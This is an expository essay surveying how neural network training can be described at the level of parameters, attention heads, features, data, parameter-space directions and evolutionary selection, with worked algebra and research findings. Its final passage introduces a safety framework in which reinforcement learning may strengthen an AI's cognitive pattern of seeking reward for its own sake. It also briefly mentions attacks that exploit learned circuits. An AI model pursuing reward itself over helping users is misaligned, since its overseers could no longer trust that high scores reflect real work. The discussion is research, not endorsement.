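# Which level of description best explains how neural networks train

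## Training a network and the levels at which it can be described

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as a passage of text, into an output, such as a probability for each word that might come next. The function contains adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, and even a small language model has millions of them. Training starts with random values and repeatedly applies a simple rule that adjusts them all slightly to make the outputs less wrong on a collection of examples. The network gains its abilities through this repetition. Researchers disagree about which terms best explain this process: single weights, groups of weights that act together, the properties of the input that the network comes to represent, or the data.

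### The update rule

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) defines a training run by four ingredients: an architecture, a dataset, an objective and a learning rule. The architecture is the form of the function f(x; θ), where x is the input and θ is all the parameters together. One can picture θ as a point in a space with one dimension for each parameter.

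The objective is the loss L(θ), a number that measures how wrong the outputs are. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and its loss is usually the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. For example, −log p is about 0.60 when p is 0.547 and about 3.08 when p is 0.046.

The learning rule uses the gradient ∇L, a list with one slope for each parameter, which gives the rate at which the loss rises as that parameter increases. A gradient step moves every parameter against its slope:

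θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η∇L(θ(t))

Here t is the step number, and η, the learning rate, sets the step size. If the slope for some weight is 2 and η is 0.01, the step lowers that weight by 0.02. In practice, each step uses a gradient estimated from a small batch of examples and often rescales the slopes, but the basic form is the same.

A seed is the random choice that fixes a run's initial weights, the order of its data, or both. A checkpoint is a copy of the parameters saved at one point during the run.

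### One ability at four levels

Closing a bracket is a convenient, small example of what a network learns to do. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) examines a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. After the text `< u , v`, the model gives `>` a probability of 0.547 as the next token. A network with random weights gives each of thousands of tokens a small probability, so the probability of `>` must have risen during training.

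At the level of parameters, training can be recorded as a table with a row for every gradient step and a column for each of the network's 67 million parameters. The table is complete, but nobody could tell from it how the network learned to handle brackets, partly because a single weight in an ordinary network takes part in many computations. Researchers have trained weight-sparse transformers, versions of the standard language-model architecture in which most weights are zero. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that single nonzero weights in a circuit that closes quoted strings match short descriptions, such as being inside a double-quoted span. Individual parameters can therefore be interpretable, at least where training has forced the network to use few of them.

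A description at the level of sub-networks follows groups of weights. In a transformer, these are usually the attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, followed the sixteen heads of a two-layer model through 50,000 training steps. For each head, they estimated how freely its weights could vary without raising the loss. These estimates were similar across heads at first, then separated into clusters that matched the heads' final roles. At 8,500 steps, some heads that would end up with other roles were still helping to predict common short sequences of tokens. One head in the second layer learned to match brackets. When Wang and colleagues disabled (ablated) it, 98% of the thousand predictions that worsened most were ones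 that completed a pair of brackets, quotation marks or similar delimiters.

Which attention head matters most for a task can depend on the random seed. *SMolLM* (2026) concerns small language models that write molecules as strings of characters, in which brackets have to match. In the larger model, one head was responsible for matching brackets. In the smaller model, the damage from ablation was spread more widely across heads, and the most important head was head 3 under two seeds and head 1 under a third.

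A network can also be divided into parts other than heads. Bushnaq and colleagues split each weight matrix into a sum of very simple matrices, and in the attention layers these pieces typically spanned several heads. Removing two pieces, both outside the attention layers, lowered the probability of `>` from 0.547 to 0.046. Much of the lost probability went to other delimiters such as `)`, so the model still tended to produce a closing symbol, but the wrong one.

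A third way to describe a network is by its features, which are properties of the input that it represents, usually as directions in its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while processing an input. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes in this way how a model handles nested lists. One internal signal switches on at every opening bracket. An attention head averages that signal over the text so far, and the size of the average represents the depth of nesting. A second head compares the depth with a threshold to decide between two ways of closing the list. At this level of description, training added a variable for depth. Since the average shrinks when the text around the brackets gets longer, the account implies that certain inputs should cause the model to make mistakes. Attacks based on this understanding worked, including on ordinary dense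 models of similar ability.

A training run can also be described by its data, without examining the network's internals. In *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025) estimated how giving more weight to one training token would change the loss on another. They repeated the estimate at successive checkpoints of Pythia, a family of language models whose developers published copies from throughout training. Very early in training, more weight on opening delimiters lowered the loss on closing ones, and vice versa. Soon, as the models came to distinguish the two kinds, more weight on one raised the loss on the other.

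The four accounts are compatible, and someone with the data, the code and every checkpoint could in principle work out all of them. That person would know the update rule and could read the weights, but would still have to choose which variables to describe training with. The fact that a description is true is not enough reason to choose it, because some descriptions would be true whatever happened during training.

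### The case for coarse quantities

Simon and colleagues are optimistic because of this openness. An experimenter can log every weight, activation, gradient and loss value, which few other sciences allow. They see the obstacle as complexity rather than opacity. All the parameters change at once, the slope for each depends on the current values of the rest, and the response is nonlinear. Researchers can also inspect the data, but no one has yet found a simple way to characterise them.

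Statistical mechanics describes a gas by summary quantities instead of following each molecule. Simon and colleagues propose a similar "learning mechanics", a mathematical theory of training that mostly predicts averages and totals over many weights and examples. They argue that these quantities follow the most regular laws. In the best-known example, the scaling law, the final loss on fresh data within a family of architectures falls as a power of the network's size, the amount of data or the computation used. In its simplest form, the law is L = aN^(−α), where L is the loss, N is one of those three quantities, and a and α are constants. Each doubling of N therefore multiplies the loss by 2^(−α).

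The case for preferring aggregate statistics is still partly unproven. Simon and colleagues concede that most of these statistics follow no simple law, or appear to follow none until someone plots them against the right quantity. Current theories also cannot reliably derive the exponent α from the data and the architecture in realistic settings.

They do not expect one level to explain everything. Learning mechanics would be the physics of deep learning, the study of internal mechanisms its biology, and the study of a model's capabilities, personality and goals its psychology. In a footnote, they compare this division with the levels of the neuroscientist David Marr, who separated the physical implementation of a computation, the algorithm that carries it out, and what the system computes. They acknowledge that the comparison is rough. Marr's levels describe a system performing a computation,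 whereas a theory of training has to explain how the system changes. The examples that change it have no obvious place in his scheme.

Some critics would put the data first. Simon and colleagues answer that the field needs a theory of both the structure in data and how a model with parameters learns it. They suspect that networks often get their learning signal from a small set of summary statistics, but leave open which ones. In the comments on *Quick Paper Review*, a critical assessment of their paper, one commenter argues that theory has grown sophisticated but still explains little about the largest language models, which suggests that the missing complexity is in the data. The commenter also cites the no-free-lunch theorems, according to which no learner can generalise well on completely arbitrary data. The reviewer replies that these theorems are just as much about the learner, since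 a rock learns nothing from any amount of data. That seems right, but it shows only that both matter, and how much each contributes to a given ability remains open.

### Features and circuits as the natural parts

The same review objects, more basically, that learning mechanics offers no hope of recovering the algorithm that any particular network has learned. Mechanistic interpretability aims to recover it by reverse-engineering the trained network. In the field's best-known manifesto, *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied an image classifier neuron by neuron. They claimed that features are "the fundamental unit of neural networks", that weights connect features into circuits, and that similar features and circuits form in different networks. They modelled these claims on early cell theory and called them speculative, noting that one of the three original claims about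 cells turned out to be badly wrong.

Their strongest example is a family of neurons that respond to curves. Images optimised to excite one of these neurons are full of curves. When a picture that excites it is rotated, the neuron stops responding and the neuron for the next orientation responds instead. Olah and colleagues also set the weights of a curve detector by hand, based on their understanding of the circuit, and got much the same behaviour. On this view, a weight is meaningful only when we know which features it connects, and a theory built on totals over weights would discard that information.

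The parts are hard to identify. One neuron in the same classifier responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Bushnaq and colleagues note that heads and whole layers often fail as units too, and that the parameters form a single vector with no obvious divisions. In their own work, the number of pieces needed for the bracket prediction depended on how strict the test was. When they removed all the seemingly unimportant pieces together, 14 pieces were enough. When an adversarial procedure could choose which of the other pieces to remove, and by how much, they had to keep 158, and the 14-piece version failed completely. Simon and colleagues list a formal definition of "feature" as an open problem. They want the two programmes to cooperate, and hope that an account of training will explain circuits as evolution explains anatomy.

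### What there is to explain

Part of the disagreement comes from treating different questions as one. Someone who asks how a network trains may want to know why the loss falls as it does, why training reached one solution rather than another, or why an ability appeared when it did.

Scaling laws describe how the loss falls. Predicting closing brackets contributes very little to the loss, which is averaged over all tokens, so a theory could predict the loss curve closely without explaining how the model matches brackets.

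Which solution a network learns is a separate matter. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to accept or reject strings of parentheses. A counting rule accepts a string of length n if o(n) = c(n), where o(j) and c(j) are the numbers of opening and closing parentheses among the first j symbols. A nesting rule also requires o(j) ≥ c(j) at every position j. The training set left out strings on which the rules disagree, such as `))((`, and every model reached at least 99% accuracy on new strings on which they agree. On the omitted strings, some models followed the counting rule, some followed the nesting rule, and a few one-layer models used only the first symbol. The number of layers, the random seed and weight decay (a pressure that shrinks weights during training) all affected which rule a model followed,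 and no one-layer model learned the nesting rule.

Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, kept the same task and changed the data. They trained 100 models on each version of the training set, combining ten seeds with ten orderings. On the original set, most models learned the counting rule and some learned the nesting rule. When they added strings that were almost properly nested, with only surplus closing parentheses at the end, all 100 models learned to count. Adding strings with almost equal counts instead raised the average score on the omitted strings from 0.310 to 0.497, where 1 means consistent nesting. Wang and Murfet had meant these strings to make the counting solution more complex by their measure, but the strings made the nesting solution simpler. Both rules classify every added string the same way, so no single added string favoured either rule. Changing the data had a strong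 effect here, but the runs of Li and colleagues show that depth and seed matter even when the data distribution stays fixed.

The frequency of a pattern in the training set can stay constant for the whole run, so it cannot by itself explain why an ability arrives at one step and not another. The explanation must also include the state of the network at that step. Among the one-layer models that Li and colleagues trained without weight decay, those that ended as counters often went through a period when their accuracy on the omitted strings matched the first-symbol rule, though their final accuracy does not show this. Experimenters can also change the timing. In a small language model, Wang and Murfet gave extra weight to tokens that repeat an earlier sequence, and the circuit that continues such repetitions formed sooner. It hardly formed at all when they set the weight of those tokens to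 zero. Lee and colleagues found that extra weight on repeated patterns speeds up this development much more if it begins when the circuit is starting to form than if it begins earlier.

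## A single gradient step, accounted for by parameters, examples and directions

A network learns everything through gradient steps, so descriptions at different levels all have to account for the same steps. For one small step, we can use simple algebra to divide the fall in the loss among the parameters, among the training examples, or among other directions in parameter space, and the shares add up to the same total each time.

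### One table, several sets of totals

Suppose there are N training examples. Let g_ij be the slope of the loss on example i with respect to parameter j, and let g_j be the average of g_ij over the N examples. The gradient ∇L is the vector of all the g_j. A gradient step changes parameter j by −ηg_j.

If the step is small, moving one parameter changes the loss by roughly its slope times the distance it moves, which is g_j × (−ηg_j). Adding this up over all the parameters gives

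ΔL ≈ −η Σ_j g_j² = −η‖∇L‖²

The loss therefore falls by η times the squared length of the mean gradient. This first-order approximation treats every slope as constant during the step.

Each g_j is itself an average over examples. Writing out that average for one of the two factors turns the loss change into a table, with one row for each parameter and one column for each example. The entry for parameter j and example i is

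A_ji = −(η/N) g_j g_ij

The row totals give a breakdown by parameter, and the column totals give one by example. Adding up a block of rows, such as all the weights in one attention head, gives the total for that sub-network.

Suppose a model with two parameters is trained on two examples. The gradient is (3, 1) for example 1 and (1, −1) for example 2, and η is 0.1. The mean gradient is (2, 0), its squared length is 4, and the loss changes by −0.4. Parameter 1 moves by −0.2, and parameter 2 doesn't move because its slopes for the two examples cancel.

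| | Example 1 | Example 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter 1 | −0.3 | −0.1 | −0.4 |
| Parameter 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | −0.3 | −0.1 | −0.4 |

The rows do not have to be parameters. Any set of perpendicular directions in parameter space will do, because by Pythagoras' theorem the squared components of the gradient still add up to its squared length. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives this table for the same step:

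| | Example 1 | Example 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction (1, 1)/√2 | −0.2 | 0 | −0.2 |
| Direction (1, −1)/√2 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.2 |
| Total | −0.3 | −0.1 | −0.4 |

After the rotation, two directions each account for half of the fall in loss, which one parameter accounted for entirely before. Other rotations could divide it in any proportion. The new table also separates a movement that improves only example 1 from one that improves both examples. Its rows are directions in parameter space, whereas features are usually directions in a network's activations, so a row does not necessarily correspond to a feature.

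Slopes change during a real step. If the slope for parameter 1 rose by 5 for each unit the parameter increased, the curvature would add ½ × 5 × 0.2² = 0.1 to the loss, which would then fall by 0.3 instead of 0.4. Dividing the step into shorter pieces and recalculating the slopes for each piece corrects this error in every version of the table. All the accounts are therefore equally exact, which leaves no reason to prefer one level to another on those grounds.

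### Examples as causes

The column totals also measure how much each example's gradient contributes to the drop in average loss. Splitting the step by the examples that caused it gives entries of −(η/N²) g_i·g_k, where the dot product g_i·g_k multiplies the matching slopes of examples i and k and adds up the results. In the small case above, the gradient of example 1 lowers the average loss by 0.25 through the loss on example 1 and by 0.05 through the loss on example 2. The gradient of example 2 lowers it by 0.05 through each, so the totals are again 0.3 and 0.1.

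*Data Shapley in One Training Run* (Wang, Mittal and colleagues, 2024) uses such dot products to estimate how each training text affects a language model's loss on other text. The estimate is based on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that divides a joint gain by giving each player a weighted average of what that player would add to every possible group of the others. Calculating it for training data normally requires retraining the model on a huge number of subsets. But to first order, the examples' contributions to a single step add up, so an example's Shapley value is its dot product multiplied by −η. For the language model GPT-2, this approximation was generally within 10% of the true loss change in a step. About 16% of the texts in the Pile, a large public dataset, received negative values, and training without them made the model improve faster.

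The Shapley value is the only rule that meets a certain set of four fairness conditions, but those conditions do not help to choose a level either. The first-order contributions of parameters add up, as those of examples do, so the same rule gives each parameter its row total.

The account by example also depends on the learning rule. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer*, compared the values of the same examples under two rules: stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which uses the plain gradient of a small batch, and the widely used Adam, which rescales each parameter's step according to its past gradients. They estimated the values by retraining the same architecture on many subsets of the data. The correlation between the two sets of values was only 0.058. An example that matters a lot under one rule may hardly matter under the other, so the dataset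 alone doesn't determine an example's contribution.

### Parameters that help and hurt

In plain gradient descent on the full training set, no row total can be positive, because −ηg_j² is never positive. But ordinary training uses small batches, and often momentum, which carries part of the earlier steps into the next one. A parameter can therefore move in a direction that raises the loss on the whole training set. The algebra does not determine how often this happens.

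In *LCA*, Lan, Liu and colleagues (2019) measured how much each parameter contributed to the change in loss during training. Their method, Loss Change Allocation, multiplies each parameter's movement by its slope on the full training set. They tested it on small image classifiers trained on handwritten digits (MNIST) and small photographs (CIFAR-10). For a ResNet trained on the photographs with SGD, first-order sums, which use only the slope at the start of each step, overstated the total fall in loss by about 1,190%. Lan and colleagues instead combined the slopes at the start, midpoint and end of each step, with extra weight on the midpoint, and used shorter intervals where necessary, which kept the total error below 1%.

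A parameter counted as helping at a given step if its movement lowered the loss. At an average step, only 50% to 58% of the parameters with any effect helped, depending on the network and the learning rule. Most parameters helped about half the time, so no select group accounted for most of the help. In the ResNet, a typical weight reversed direction about every seven steps. The loss change attributed to one parameter at one step is accurate, but its sign is not much more predictable than a coin toss.

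Adding up the rows by layer showed that the first and last layers of the ResNet raised the loss over the whole of training, consistently across ten runs. Freezing the first layer at its random starting values brought no overall benefit, because the other layers then lowered the loss by less. Freezing the last layer, however, lowered the final training loss.

Lan and colleagues suspected that the last layer was responding too late. With their usual momentum setting, each update used gradients that were on average nine steps old. As they reduced this delay for the last layer alone, its total moved almost linearly from hurting to helping, while the neighbouring layers got worse and eventually began to hurt. A layer's share therefore depends on what the other layers are doing and isn't a fixed measure of its importance. Still, grouping parameters by layer led to an intervention that improved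 training and would have been hard to find by looking at single parameters.

### A whole run as a sum over training examples

The same algebra works for a network's output. Domingos (2020), in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, used it to describe the result of an entire training run. Let f(x) be the output for a new input x, and x_i the input of training example i. Domingos took the loss as a sum over the examples, so a small step changes the output by about

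Δf(x) ≈ −η Σ_i L′_i K_t(x, x_i), where K_t(x, x_i) = ∇f(x)·∇f(x_i)

L′_i is the rate at which the loss on example i rises with the network's output for it. K_t measures a kind of similarity at step t: two inputs are similar if the same small changes to the parameters would move both outputs in the same direction. Adding up all the steps, in the limit where they are infinitely small, gives

f_final(x) = f_initial(x) + Σ_i a_i K(x, x_i)

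Here K is the total of K_t along the path the parameters took, and a_i is an average of −L′_i along that path, weighted by K_t.

This looks like a kernel machine, an older type of model that compares a new input with stored training examples and takes a weighted sum of the similarities. Domingos concluded that deep networks are approximately kernel machines. In his view, this casts doubt on the common belief that deep networks work by discovering new representations of the data.

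The formula only partly resembles an ordinary kernel machine, which gives each training example a weight that is the same for every prediction. Here a_i changes with x, as Domingos acknowledged in a remark after the proof. Both a_i and K also depend on the whole path through parameter space. In *Can neural networks extrapolate?*, Courtois, Morel and Arias (2022) found the changing weights difficult to interpret and pointed out that only the network's rate of change at each moment is exactly a kernel machine.

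In *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models*, Bell, Geyer and colleagues (2023) partly answered this objection by showing that a network trained in steps of ordinary size is exactly a sum of kernel machines, one for each step. For classifiers trained with the usual −log p loss, they could merge these into a single machine with fixed weights, because the derivative of the loss with respect to log p is always −1. But the kernel still contains the gradients from every step, so writing it down requires training the network first.

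Extremely wide networks are an exception. Their parameters barely move, so the similarities at the start of training remain nearly correct throughout, and a theorist can use them to predict the result. *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (Guo, He and Morel, 2026) notes that the best practical networks clearly outperform such fixed kernels, and that their similarities change considerably during training. When a network develops a new representation, K_t changes. The theorem is therefore compatible with networks discovering representations, and I don't think it supports Domingos's stronger conclusion.

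Guo and colleagues also extend the theorem to SGD, momentum and Adam with steps of finite size, where it describes the expected output with an error proportional to the learning rate. The theorem's sum over training examples describes a network's successes and failures alike, so it cannot by itself explain the difference. For example, Courtois and colleagues trained an image network to fill in the outlines of shapes. It was almost perfect on shapes like those in its training set but failed on very different ones, although a simple rule solves the task: a point is inside if a line from the edge of the image crosses the outline an odd number of times. A small network designed for a one-dimensional version of the task learned the rule. After training on strings with 10 marked points, it had an error of 10⁻⁷ on strings with 20. When the researchers slightly enlarged one of its components, training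 no longer converged.

### Finding the carries in addition

Equally exact accounts can still differ in what researchers learn from them. Mircea, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws*, studied an abrupt slowdown early in the training of language models with 14 million to 472 million parameters. The total loss shows only that progress slows. An account by token can separate two possible reasons: the changes on individual tokens may shrink, or gains on some tokens may increasingly cancel losses on others. In symbols,

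|ΔL| = M(1 − D)

where M is the average size of the change per token and D is the proportion that cancels. During the slowdown, M fell from 0.75 to 0.5, which alone would make progress 1.5 times slower. D rose from 0.5 to 0.95, which alone would make it 10 times slower. The formula holds for any run, but the measurements could have come out the other way.

*Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) splits the loss by both example and direction. Its method, POLCA (Projection Oriented Loss Change Allocation), amounts to building the rotated table above repeatedly during training.

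At regular checkpoints, the method chooses the direction in which the loss has the greatest curvature, among those perpendicular to the directions already chosen. It later drops any direction along which the average loss rose over the run. For each example and each remaining direction, it multiplies the network's movement along the direction by the slope of that example's loss, and adds a small correction for curvature. The running total of these values gives a loss curve for each example and direction. A clustering algorithm then groups curves of similar shape, without any information about what the examples have in common.

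Kangaslahti and colleagues tried this on a transformer with 9 million parameters that learned to add pairs of three-digit numbers. To get a digit of the answer right, the model has to add the two digits in that column and sometimes a 1 carried from the column to its right. When the researchers clustered the ordinary loss curves, the groups largely matched the position of the digit in the answer. They did not separate out carrying, since only 51% of the digits in the best cluster involved a carry. That share rose to 97% when they split the loss by direction as well, and to 79% when they split it by individual parameters, as in Loss Change Allocation.

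This is probably because one digit can depend on both abilities, and its ordinary loss curve mixes them. If movement along some direction mainly improves carrying, the curve for that direction can show that improvement separately.

It is less clear how much the result depends on the particular directions. Perpendicular directions chosen at random still produced a cluster with 90% carries, though it captured a smaller share of all the carries. Using 50 directions also gives many more clusters to pick the best from. The researchers also chose their directions and clustering settings partly because they worked well on this task. The experiment is good evidence that splitting by direction shows something that can't be seen in the loss on each example, but weaker evidence that directions of high curvature are the natural units of learning.

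They also applied POLCA to a model with 40 million parameters trained on English Wikipedia. Of the 26 directions they kept, 22 had at least one cluster that fitted a simple grammatical description. One cluster, for example, contained the words "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Along another direction, the loss fell for noun phrases that rename the noun before them and rose for similar-looking phrases such as items in a list. The researchers wrote these descriptions after seeing the clusters, so unlike in the carrying experiment, they had no known answer to check them against. A stronger test in either setting would block movement along a direction during training and check whether the matching ability fails to develop.

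### Why a smooth loss can hide sudden steps

Kangaslahti and colleagues illustrate their idea with two S-shaped curves. The loss drops sharply along one direction early in training and along another later, and the sum of the two curves falls more gradually than either. Adding more curves makes the sum smoother. Suppose a network acquires 100 abilities, one every 100 steps, and each lowers the loss by 0.01 in a single sudden drop. Over 10,000 steps, the total loss looks almost like a straight line from 1 to 0.

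Ren, Nichani and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks*, proved that something similar happens in a simplified two-layer network. The function it has to learn is a sum of many components, and component p has a strength proportional to p^(−β), with β greater than ½. The network makes almost no progress on a component for a long time and then learns it abruptly, at a time proportional to p^β. By time t it has learned the components up to about t^(1/β), in suitable units. The squared strengths of the rest add up to an error proportional to

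t^((1−2β)/β)

If β is 1, the network learns the components at evenly spaced times and the error falls as 1/t. Many abrupt changes thus produce a smooth power law, like the scaling laws that describe large models. The proof assumes unstructured random inputs and components in perpendicular directions, so it shows that the mechanism is possible but not that it operates in language models.

A smooth overall loss curve is not evidence of hidden steps either, because many gradual improvements also add up to a smooth curve. In the addition experiment, Kangaslahti and colleagues looked for breakthroughs after step 1,000, when the average loss had levelled off. They found them in 36% of the POLCA clusters, 3% of the clusters from random directions, and none of those from the ordinary loss. However, they date a breakthrough to when a curve accelerates most, and even a very gradual curve has such a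 point. The percentages therefore measure how often the sharpest change came late, and are weak evidence of how sudden it was. Some of the plotted curves do drop steeply, but the large difference between POLCA and random directions means that the choice of directions affects which changes a researcher will see as steps.

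## Descriptions that fit every training run

A researcher can divide the fall in the loss among any complete set of perpendicular directions in parameter space, and the shares will always add up to the total. Two popular ways of describing training are almost as flexible. One compares training to natural selection, in which parts of the network compete and the useful ones spread. The other describes the network as carrying out an algorithm it learned in training. With enough freedom to choose the parts, or to decide what counts as carrying out an algorithm, a researcher can make either description fit any run, so a good fit is not evidence that the description explains anything.

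### One change, two sets of books

Biologists have long disagreed about whether natural selection acts on genes, organisms or groups. Much of the debate concerns an equation that George Price published in 1970. In *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, Frank (2025) derives the equation from a definition and applies it to machine learning.

Suppose type i makes up a share q_i of a population and has a trait value z_i, such as a height. One generation later its share is q′_i and the trait value of its descendants is z′_i. Its relative fitness is the factor by which its share grew, w_i = q′_i/q_i. The population mean z̄ changes by

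Δz̄ = Σ_i q′_i z′_i − Σ_i q_i z_i

Adding and subtracting Σ_i q′_i z_i splits this into two parts:

Δz̄ = Σ_i (q′_i − q_i) z_i + Σ_i q′_i (z′_i − z_i)

Since q′_i = w_i q_i and the average relative fitness is 1, the first part is the average of wz minus the average of z, which is the covariance of fitness and trait. The second part is the average of wΔz. The result is the Price equation:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(wΔz)

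The covariance is the change caused by some types spreading at the expense of others. The other term is the change between parents and their descendants. Frank calls the equation a tautology because it defines fitness by the shares before and after the change. It would also hold for the average price of the books in a shop, even if the owner restocked at random. Each title's "fitness" would be the growth in its share of the stock.

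The same change can also be broken down correctly in more than one way. In a hypothetical example, two groups of 100 organisms reproduce without changing type. Each organism's number of offspring is one plus five times the proportion of cooperators in its group, minus one if the organism itself cooperates.

| | Group A | Group B | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperators at the start | 80 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 100 of 200 |
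| Offspring per cooperator | 4 | 1 | 3.4 on average |
| Offspring per non-cooperator | 5 | 2 | 2.6 on average |
| Cooperators in the next generation | 320 of 420 | 20 of 180 | 340 of 600 |
| Change in the cooperators' share | 80% to 76.2% | 20% to 11.1% | 50% to 56.7% |

Counted as individuals, cooperators leave more offspring on average than non-cooperators, and selection among individuals accounts for the whole rise of 6.7 percentage points. But cooperators do worse than their neighbours in both groups. Their share rises overall only because the group with more of them grows faster. Frank obtains this second account by applying the Price equation to the groups and then again inside each group. With w̄ for the average number of offspring, which is 3 here, the equation becomes

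w̄Δz̄ = Cov(w_g, z_g) + E(Cov_g(w, z))

where w_g and z_g are the averages for a group, and Cov_g is the covariance among its members. Selection between groups now adds 12 points and selection within groups removes 5.3.

The equation is true for any way of sorting the organisms, even if the groups aren't real. If someone split the same 200 organisms into two lists, each containing half of each kind from each group, the term for selection between lists would be zero and the term for selection within lists would be 6.7 points.

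### What biologists made of it

In 2002 the biologist Benjamin Kerr and the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith compared two ways of assigning fitness in models of populations with groups. A modeler can give each individual a fitness that depends on its group, or give each group a fitness and specify how its members share it. Anyone who has one set of numbers can calculate the other. They concluded that neither method is uniquely correct, and that biologists benefit from being able to switch between them.

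Defenders of the gene's-eye view, such as George Williams and Richard Dawkins, wanted to track natural selection through genes. They argued that genes survive as copies for many generations, whereas organisms die and groups dissolve. Critics including Stephen Jay Gould replied that changes in gene frequency may record the outcome of selection without causing it.

The philosopher Samir Okasha has examined cases in which the breakdown misleads about causes. Suppose tall organisms always have two offspring and short ones always have one, whichever group they live in. If 80% of one group and 20% of the other are tall, the taller group grows faster. The overall share of tall organisms rises by 16.7 points, and the Price equation attributes 6 of those points to selection between groups, even though group membership has no effect on how many offspring an organism has. A tall organism that moved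 to the other group would still have two offspring. In the earlier example, a cooperator that moved from group A to group B would have about one instead of four.

So there can be a fact about which level matters, but that fact is about how an individual's fitness depends on its surroundings, which the division into terms leaves out. Similarly, in a network, a sum for each attention head may be correct even if the division into heads made no difference to how the network learned.

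### Gradient descent as selection

To connect the Price equation with optimisation, Frank fits a straight line to fitness as a function of the trait. If the slope of that line is f, then Cov(w, z) = f Var(z). For many traits, the variance becomes a matrix M and f becomes a list of slopes. Frank then writes a general law for the change in a set of parameters θ:

Δθ = Mf + b + ξ

The "force" f pushes towards better performance, the "metric" M rescales the push in each direction, the "bias" b contains other systematic changes such as momentum, and ξ is random noise. In stochastic gradient descent, f is the downhill slope of the loss and M is the learning rate. Adam's separate scale for each parameter goes into M, and its momentum goes into b.

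A normal training run has one network and no population. Frank gets from a population to a single network by letting the population's variation shrink, so that the slope f becomes a gradient. The variance would then vanish too, so something else has to supply M. In biology M is the population's actual variation, while in an optimiser the designer chooses it. Frank presents the law as a mathematical structure, not an empirical hypothesis. Any update fits it, because b can include whatever Mf doesn't account for. The formula helps in comparing optimisers, but it cannot show that the parts of a network competed.

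Measuring circuits by their share of a network's output can also make them appear to compete when they don't. Suppose three circuits contribute 1, 1 and 2 units to the output, and later contribute 2, 1 and 5. Their shares change from 25%, 25% and 50% to 25%, 12.5% and 62.5%, which gives them fitnesses of 1, 0.5 and 1.25. The second circuit seems to have lost half its share to rivals, although perhaps nothing affected it. The first seems not to have grown, although its contribution doubled. Before concluding that circuits compete (or frequencies, in networks that learn modular addition), researchers need to show that weakening one of them helps the others grow.

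A more demanding comparison begins with a specific process. An organism with a genome θ, a list of continuous numbers, produces an exact copy of itself and a mutant θ + δ. The small change δ is equally likely in every direction. One of the two survives, and the mutant's chance of doing so rises with its advantage in fitness F, which for a tiny mutation is about ∇F·δ. Write that chance as s₀ + s₁(∇F·δ), where s₀ and s₁ are positive constants. For every mutation that points partly sideways to the gradient, there is a mirror image with the same chance of survival, so the sideways movements cancel. Mutations that point uphill survive more often than those that point downhill. If v is the variance of δ in each direction, the average surviving mutation is

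E(δ) = (s₁/s₀) v ∇F

which is a step of gradient ascent.

This derivation requires a fitness function that never changes, extremely small mutations and no exchange of genes between lineages. In a larger population, each mutation must also spread through the whole population or die out before the next one appears. If genes mix completely, however, several mutations can spread at once and the result still holds. Real organisms do not meet these conditions, and even if they did, only the average step would match that of gradient descent. In stochastic gradient descent, the randomness comes from the choice of training examples. Suppose two parameters have equal slopes on every example, and these slopes average to zero over the dataset. Gradient descent on small batches will move the two parameters together at every step, while mutation will move them independently.

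### Drift that depends on the unit

Grimmer (2026), in *Direct From Darwin*, objects that Frank's law classifies optimisers without showing whether any evolutionary process could produce them. Grimmer starts instead from an asexual population in which fitness depends only on an organism's own genome and the environment. If the genomes form a narrow bell curve with mean φ and variance σ² in every direction, then from generation g to generation g + 1 the mean moves by approximately

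φ_(g+1) − φ_g = σ_g² ∇log F(φ_g) + ξ_g

The variance has taken over the role of the learning rate. Mutation adds μ² to it in each generation, so the curve would eventually become too wide for the formula. To prevent this, one can follow only a randomly chosen part of the population. The part has a smaller variance than the whole, but its centre is usually somewhere else, which introduces the noise ξ. The variance of that noise has to be

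μ² − (σ²_(g+1) − σ_g²)

Unlike the Price equation, this condition excludes some training runs. The learning rate can fall only if extra noise is added, and it cannot rise by more than μ² per step. Adam fails the condition because its momentum adds past movement to each step. Grimmer has to alter it so that past movement instead stretches the variance along its direction.

The choice of sub-populations remains free, however. Grimmer calls it bookkeeping and proves that any division works as long as one weights the parts by their accumulated fitness when recombining them. This bears on an old dispute between Ronald Fisher, who thought that evolution was mostly predictable selection in large populations, and Sewall Wright, who gave a large role to drift, the random wandering of small ones. Grimmer illustrates the dispute with a maze in which fitness is the same everywhere in the corridors and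 zero at the walls. The total population spreads through the corridors and reaches the exit without any chance events, but a single lineage, which Grimmer follows by choosing a small part of the population at random in each generation, gets out only by drifting. If one always chose the most typical part instead, the lineage would never leave its corridor.

Whether drift was necessary therefore depends on which unit one follows, and both answers come from the same equations. The choice of unit can still matter. Grimmer's units are collections of whole genomes, and the proof assumes that the fitness of each does not depend on how common the others are. Parts of a single network violate that assumption all the time. For example, once one circuit has learned to predict closing brackets, a second circuit with the same function does little to lower the loss further.

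### Selection among motives

Some AI safety researchers use selection to predict how language models will behave after training. The behavioral selection model treats an AI as a mixture of "cognitive patterns", computations that influence what it does. Reinforcement learning strengthens behaviour that earns a high score (the reward), so a pattern gains influence when the behaviour it produces earns a high reward. Such patterns could include seeking reward for its own sake and wanting to help users.

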